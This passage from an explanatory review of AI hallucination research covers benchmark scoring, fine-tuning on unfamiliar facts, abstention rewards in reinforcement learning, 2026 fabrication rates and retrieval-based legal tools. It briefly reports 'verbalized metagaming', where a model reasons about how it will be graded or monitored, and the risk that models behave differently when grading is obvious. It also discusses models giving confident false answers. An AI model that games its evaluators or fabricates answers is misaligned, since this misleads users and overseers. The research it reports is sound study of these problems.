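In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. With a penalty of 1 point per false answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. Both would score higher by declining every question.

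When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower score in the first test didn't come from knowing less. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by less than 6. If its original answers stayed much the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it was unlikely to get right, which suggests that OpenAI's training had made use of some internal signal of doubt.

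### A consistency check that lowers accuracy

In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple method of reducing fabrication would look like an improvement. A model answers a question twice, and the same model then compares the two answers. If they agree, the program returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this check with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions:

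| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | False, without check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of false answers come from subtracting each model's penalized score from its accuracy, so they may be a point out.)

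The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third from Claude. But it also discarded some correct answers, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each false answer, all four models scored higher with the check, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 73%, compared with 71% without it, and the other three models also gained one or two points. At zero penalty, the prompt told the model to guess, so when the two answers disagreed, the program now picked the better one instead of abstaining as before. The improvement therefore came from changing the method as well as from stating the rule.

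Under a penalty of 1, the researchers did use the same check, and it helped whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Stating the penalty mainly improved the answers models gave without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But even when told the penalty, the models were not cautious enough. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

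The researchers ran the models with default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The check also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, and a developer might reject it because of that expense, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

### From scores to developers' decisions

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but not that any developer rejected a method because it lowered accuracy. Showing that would take internal records of why a company chose one version of a model over another, or models that differ only in the score their developer used.

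Indirect evidence suggests that developers care about these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists results on several of the tests in the review, and OpenAI has published results on many of them. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often present SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, although the test's designers intended otherwise. Such figures probably have some influence on what a company releases.

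But developers don't base every decision on accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA. Some leading tests have also changed since the review. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, subtracts wrong answers from right ones in the main score of its factual knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The company also runs a test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Models evaluated on these tests still fabricate, so accuracy scores can't be the only reason fabrication persists.

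Kalai and colleagues wrote the paper at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and OpenAI builds models and publishes scores on the kind of tests the paper criticizes. A developer would be more comfortable blaming tests that the whole industry uses than its own training choices. That is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim about how companies behave. It is not an objection to the proof, which anyone can check in a few lines, and the code for the experiment is public.

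Open rubrics also have limits. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident an answer should be, so questions without a scoring rule are closer to normal use. A model may also respond differently when a prompt makes it obvious that the answer will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already tracks a behaviour it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning considers how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that abstains well under a stated penalty might still guess when a user asks for someone's birthday. Scoring replies only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves out answers such as "I would guess 1887, but check it", which are often the most useful.

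### True facts that a model doesn't know

Scores used during training affect a model more directly than a leaderboard does. But post-training can also encourage fabrication without scores, when the people who write example answers for fine-tuning include facts the model never learned in pretraining.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model now several generations old. They used questions built from facts in the database Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded an organization. To find out which facts the model knew, they asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's greedy answer and 16 sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

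The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the examples. If the researchers stopped then, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen.

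The damage was greatest when every fine-tuning example was an unknown fact. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly with greedy choice, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone did not cause this drop, because a copy fine-tuned only on such well-known facts barely changed on the same questions, going from 98.7% to 98.4%.

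Across all the sets, a simple formula described the results fairly well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has fitted (now answers correctly), and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% when it has fitted both halves. Unknown facts also reduced accuracy, though by less, on seven kinds of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning examples.

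The harmful examples did damage because they were unfamiliar to the model, not because they were false, so replacing false statements with true ones would not have prevented this. Zucchet and colleagues saw similar damage when they fine-tuned a small model on facts about new people. However, Gekhman and colleagues required the model to answer every question, so their figures for wrong answers don't show how often it would have fabricated if it could abstain. They also accepted only exact matches. The expected answer to "Where is Benedict located?" was Hubbard County, so the model would have got no credit for naming the right state.

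*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work on why this happens. One finding is that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers that its fine-tuning examples gave to unfamiliar questions. If those were all specific names and dates, the model will produce one too. Another finding is that when a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so it may give a newly learned town as the location of something else.

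The first finding suggests a remedy. If a model imitates what it learned to say about unfamiliar matters, developers can teach it to say "I don't know" about them. This only works if they first find out what that model doesn't know, as Gekhman and colleagues did, because the same example may remind one model of something it knows and teach another to guess.

### What people prefer

In preference training, people or a model used in their place choose the better of two replies. A separate program learns to predict those choices, and developers train the assistant to give replies that this program rates highly. If raters can't check someone's birthday, they may well prefer a specific date to "I don't know", and a confident tone to a hesitant one. Training would then teach the assistant to sound sure whether or not it is right.

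This is plausible, but preference training doesn't consistently increase false answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on two small models, using four sets of factual questions. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered from memory, preference training raised its average share of false answers from 53.1% to 57.8%. But the model also abstained more often, and its share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%, so it didn't simply guess more. When the prompt included retrieved documents, preference training reduced false answers from 54.1% to 49.6% and increased right ones.

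These figures count right and wrong answers and don't measure tone. The result of preference training must also depend on what the raters preferred, and Kalai and colleagues list training on human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucination. Preference training's effect on calibration is still its clearest link to excessive confidence. A company that told raters to check facts and reward honest doubt could train a model to be less overconfident.

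### Rewards for right answers only

The proof about guessing also applies to training when developers use reinforcement learning on scored tasks. A model tries a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check answers easily.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but a correct solution earned 1 point and everything else earned 0. Every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a point.

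Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions without a definite answer. In one original problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The researchers removed the condition that the numbers start with 1, so the erased number could be 7 from the numbers 1 to 69 or 37 from the numbers 27 to 44. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

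After reinforcement learning, every model tested abstained less often on unanswerable questions. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The model had tried to answer most of these problems even before the training, so reinforcement learning made an existing weakness worse.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for "I don't know" on those. The same model then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It scored 85% on ordinary school mathematics, compared with 90% after the standard training, and its score on a harder set of 40 competition problems fell from 57% to 50%. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and did not improve much until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

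The effect spread beyond mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, the Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But their tests of answerable questions were all in mathematics and science, so the model might also have started declining ordinary factual questions it could answer. Noise in the training set may have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

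### Giving abstention its own score

Wei and colleagues changed the reward itself. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model gives several answers to the same question and a program compares their scores. Each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the spread of the scores

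Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". Under a two-way reward, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1, so both replies get −1 and neither has an advantage. If the group also contains a right answer, training makes "I don't know" less likely. Abstention can therefore lose ground but never gain any. (Scoring everything else as 0 instead of −1 would change nothing, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the spread.)

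Under a three-way reward, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a false answer scores −1. If a group has one "I don't know" and one false answer, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so "I don't know" has an advantage of 1 and the false answer −1. In a larger group, "I don't know" scores above the average whenever false answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore favors abstaining when an answer is less than 50% likely to be right, which is the threshold for a penalty of 1.

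The difference in results was large. The table shows Llama 3.1's average results when it answered from memory, with abstentions as the remainder:

| Training | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
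| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward cut false answers by about 43 percentage points and right answers by about 6. It also did better than fine-tuning with "I don't know", the remedy suggested by the work on unfamiliar facts. For that method, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. The two models abstained about equally often, but the one trained with the three-way reward got 31.0% right and the fine-tuned one got 19.9%, so the three-way model was much better at choosing when to abstain.

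This comparison comes closer to testing the causal claim than the leaderboard experiment does, because the researchers changed the score for "I don't know" and observed how training changed the model. The pretraining text was the same in both cases, so bad pretraining data can't account for the difference between 63.3% and 20.5%. Whether commercial developers use rewards like the two-way version remains untested.

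Caution reduced the number of right answers on the hardest set, whose questions require several steps. The share of right answers from memory there was 8.2% with the three-way reward and 16.4% with the two-way one. Wei and colleagues also judged the models mainly by right answers minus false ones, which the three-way reward trains for, so a better result on that measure is hardly surprising. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model with more knowledge would need to abstain less often.

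### Fabrication rates in late 2026

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess, and the published rates measure different things. Artificial Analysis reports three results for AA-Omniscience v1.1, which covers subjects such as law, health and software. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rewards right answers and penalizes false ones, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

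hallucination rate = false / (false + partial + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a false answer in half the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were false.

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46. If the net score is simply right answers minus false ones, as Artificial Analysis (2025) described it when the test first appeared, the other figures follow approximately:

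| Model | Right | False | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, but it also gave more than four times as many false ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. It scores higher than Carbon if errors carry no penalty, and lower if each error loses more than about half a point.

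Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered at most about half the questions correctly. A model can thus have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer, as well as because it knows a lot. The names Argon and Carbon are also easy to confuse, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon has the lower rate.

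Newer models don't always abstain more. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 tended to answer more often when it was uncertain, and that its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's measure rose to 50%. That figure predates the October revision, which removed questions that had become too easy, so it can't be compared with those in the table. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more false ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

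Developers' own tests add to the variety. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% false. This is a share of all questions, so it is more comparable to the 22% for Fable 5.1 than to that model's hallucination rate of 69%. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the denominator, since 4.2% of all claims, of all replies or of failed questions would be very different results.

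Newer language models seem to invent references much less often. *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*, describes an analysis that repeated prompts from earlier studies on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The researchers published the analysis as a blog post, without peer review. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in scientific papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models and some still use older ones.

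## Accurate documents in the prompt and false answers

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, so the prompt often contains text that the model could repeat. If good input gave good output, an accurate document that answers the question would guarantee a right answer. This prediction is easier to check than claims about pretraining text, because anyone can compare the document with the answer.

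Companies that sell legal research tools have come close to offering such a guarantee. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval had cut hallucinations in one product "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims.

### From the question to the documents

A typical retrieval system works as follows.

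1. A program turns the user's question into search terms or into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares these with the documents in a database and selects the ones that look most similar.
3. It may then filter the results and extract the passages that seem most useful.
4. It puts the passages in the prompt together with the question.
5. The model writes its answer.

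Suppose somebody asks when a town's library opened. The program might fetch a page about a library in another town of the same name, or a page about the right library that doesn't give the opening date. Even if the page says that the library opened in 1887, the model might answer 1878.

The model could give a false date in all three situations, even if every document was accurate. If the page is missing or gives no date, someone who uses "garbage" broadly could say that the input lacked the fact. The model could also have said it didn't know, but training that rewards guessing discourages that answer. If the page gives 1887 and the model answers 1878, the input did contain the fact, so this case is the clear counterexample to "good input gives good output".

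### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues asked three tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

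People with legal expertise then graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked a supporting source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
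| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison slightly favors the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Ask Practical Law AI's rate is also low because it seldom gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

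Magesh and colleagues could suggest causes for the hallucinations because each tool showed the documents it had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar.

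Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. For example, one answer was that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

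These percentages are less certain than the examples. An answer could have several causes, and the tools did not show exactly which passages the model had received. In the Second Life case, though, the source the model cited contradicts its claim.

An old legal judgment accurately records what a court decided, but a later court may have rejected its rule. If so, a tool that applies the rule misinforms the lawyer even though it copied its source correctly. The source is outdated, like an old web page about a town's librarian, and the fix is to add the later judgment to the prompt.

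*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the peer-reviewed version, reports the same hallucination rates. But LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues also chose hard questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

### Documents that settle the question

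The legal study left some doubt about what text the model had been given. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed much of that doubt by sorting questions by whether the supplied documents contained enough information to answer them. They call the context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

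People labelled 115 difficult questions in this way, and the context was sufficient for about 55% of them. The researchers then had five models answer.

| Model | False, sufficient context | Declined, sufficient context | False, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
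| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Better retrieval would therefore have helped every model but would not have eliminated false answers from any of them. The samples are small (Claude's 3.2% is two answers), and the models are several generations old.

Some of the false answers in the first column may not be the model's fault. A document can count as sufficient context even if it is inaccurate, so a model could repeat the document's mistake and be marked wrong. Joren and colleagues found cases in larger data sets where the document and the official answer disagreed. In other cases, the document contained the necessary information, but the model failed to combine facts from different passages or do the arithmetic.

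Documents also made models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Much of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when a document gives it the answer. But Joren and colleagues suggest that any additional text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't settle the question.

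### Summaries

Summarization is a simpler test, because there is no search to go wrong and the article contains everything the model needs. Vectara, a company with its own language models, runs a public leaderboard for this task. Models summarize articles, and a detection program checks whether each article supports its summary.

In August 2025 the top models had very low rates, with AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B at 0.6% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms. Vectara later introduced a harder set of documents, for which Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. These figures are second-hand, so they are a rough guide at best. The rise from under 1% also does not show that models got worse, because the documents changed.

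The leaderboard counts unsupported additions as well as contradictions, so its rates overstate how often summaries contradict the article. The detection program also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), acknowledges limitations in current detection methods and proposes having a language model judge summaries with the help of examples that people have labelled. The paper still reports that models add unsupported information or contradict the text when the prompt contains the relevant passage.

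### Familiar associations

A model may contradict a fact stated in the prompt because it follows a more familiar pattern. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The association between short distances and walking is usually sound, but it doesn't suit this question.

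Hu and colleagues describe the competition with a formula, which in simplified notation is

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(right)] × c

Here π(shortcut) is how common the familiar association is in the training text, and π(right) is how common the association required by the question is. The factor c compares how firmly each association leads to its answer. When the product is well above one, the model favours the shortcut.

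The formula makes the strong assumption that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations. Hu and colleagues also consider prompts that shift the balance by a limited amount. Suppose c is 1 and training favours walking by 20 to 1, but the mention of a car wash favours driving by 5 to 1. Walking still wins by 4 to 1. If the prompt favoured driving by 100 to 1, driving would win by 5 to 1. Accurate information in the prompt therefore helps the correct answer, but may not outweigh the association learned in training.

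To test everyday cases like this one, they wrote 500 questions with two possible actions each, and stated the deciding fact in the prompt. Gemini chose the wrong action on 3.6% of them, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model on 36.4%. Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one, the expected answer is that a colleague should message a projection operator during a live show rather than walk over and speak to them. But a trailer plainly has to be at the test site to have its brakes tested, and models got questions of that kind wrong too.

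In a second test, the models had to recall the deciding fact themselves. Each of 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Given only the two names, the models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts in two separate questions. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist, it answered both of these questions correctly, which shows that it had the facts but did not use them.

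When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models' answers usually followed the prompt here, unlike on some of the everyday questions. One difference is that the profiles state the facts to be compared, whereas in a question about a car wash the model has to infer why the car matters.

These results don't prove that frequency in the training text causes the errors, because Hu and colleagues could not inspect that text. A preference for famous people does not explain the errors, because the models made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations cause them, such as one between a scientist and an award. Gemini helped to write the questions about scientists, so its low error rate on them is hard to compare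 with the other models' rates.

### When the question contains the mistake

Magesh and colleagues also give an example in which, unlike the cases so far, the prompt contained a false premise. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther. Another judge wrote the opinion, which was unpublished and rarely cited.

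The question named a judge, Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, and the shared name probably explains why the search found *Luther v. Locke*. But the user never mentioned that case or claimed that Wilgarten had written it. The model repeated the question's false premise that he existed, but it fabricated the claim that he had written the case. Naming a real judge instead might have prevented both errors, so the false premise probably contributed to the fabrication.

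A model can also respond well to a question with a false premise. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process. It replied that intentional interference can violate that right but negligent interference cannot, and cited cases for both points. In another reply, it corrected an outdated assumption about a time limit for lawsuits and cited the current law.

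In these cases, false input led to true output, which refutes the strict claim that bad input gives bad output. Accuracy was higher on questions with false premises than on any other type. The score is somewhat generous, because on these questions alone a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of the false-premise questions. There were also only 22 such questions, too few to show much about how often assistants accept false premises in general.

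An ambiguous question can lead a model to give a misleading answer even when the question and the documents contain nothing false. Joren and colleagues imagine a user who asks what sport Mia plays. The documents say that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. If the assistant answers "basketball", its statement is true of one Mia but may mislead a user who meant the other. Although the question is incomplete, the documents describe both Mias, so the assistant could avoid the mistake by giving both answers or asking which Mia the user means.

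It seems fair to blame the prompt alone only when it leaves the model no reasonable way to avoid a false answer. Such prompts would be rare, because a model can usually correct a false premise, ask what the user means or decline. If a user tells the model to repeat a false sentence word for word, the prompt is clearly responsible, but the model hasn't fabricated anything.

### Dividing the blame

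Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, try to measure how much hallucination is due to the prompt and how much to the model. They gave five open models the same tasks with several kinds of prompt and recorded how often each model hallucinated. Vague or misleading prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for prompts that led the model through the problem step by step.

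They define a model's prompt sensitivity as the average distance between its hallucination rate for each kind of prompt and its overall average. If a model hallucinates 20% of the time with four kinds of prompt and 40% with a fifth, its average is 24%, and its sensitivity is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 16)/5, or 6.4 percentage points. A similar measure, model variability, compares models given the same prompt. High sensitivity with low variability means that the prompt is the main cause of the hallucinations, and the reverse means that the model is.

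The fall from 38.3% to 18.1% suggests that wording matters, but the comparison has problems. One "vague" prompt asks for more about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", which is false rather than vague. The example step-by-step prompt includes the right answer, Bern. If the prompts in the experiment were similar, some of the improvement came from giving the model the answer.

The classification is also weak. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a score high if it is above the median of the five models, so some models will usually count as highly sensitive even if wording has little effect on any of them. By that rule, Mistral 7B scores low on both measures and should be unclassified, but the survey says its hallucinations have a mixed origin.

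When a false premise in the prompt misleads one model and another corrects it, the first model's error required both the premise and the model's tendency to accept it. Removing either would have prevented the error, so even with a better measure, there is no natural way to attribute, say, 60% of it to the prompt and 40% to the model.

### How much retrieval helps

How much retrieval helps depends on whether the documents answer the question and how well the model uses them. Hu and colleagues' scientist test is close to the best case because it supplied exactly the right profiles, and nearly all the errors disappeared. The legal tools had to find their own documents and hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Neither study measures the live web search in the newest assistants, because Hu and colleagues switched search off and the legal tools date from 2024.

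Retrieval can also produce many more right answers without removing many false ones. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on questions that required it to combine several facts:

| Mistral 7B | Right | Declined | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| With documents | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |

The share of right answers rose by 22 percentage points, but the share of false ones fell by only 4. Most of the gain was matched by a drop in the number of questions the model declined. On another set of questions, false answers fell further, from 60.4% to 44.2%.

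Making the assistant decline whenever the documents don't settle the question would discard correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' study, the larger models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often because they could answer without the documents. The researchers instead combined a judgment of whether the documents settled the question with the model's own estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models answered, by at most 2% to 10% depending on the model.

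Documents can also help detect false answers after the model has given them. Hu and colleagues tried to detect when a small Llama model, choosing between two scientists, picked the wrong one. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, because the model was often consistently wrong. A program that checked both scientists' full profiles against the question scored 0.99. But it received the right profiles, whereas an ordinary assistant would first have to find them.

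Lawyers who check an answer by hand have to read the cited decisions as well as confirm that they exist. *Luther v. Locke* and *People v. Lopez* are both real, but confirming this won't reveal that Wilgarten did not write the first or that the second overturned the rule it supposedly supports.
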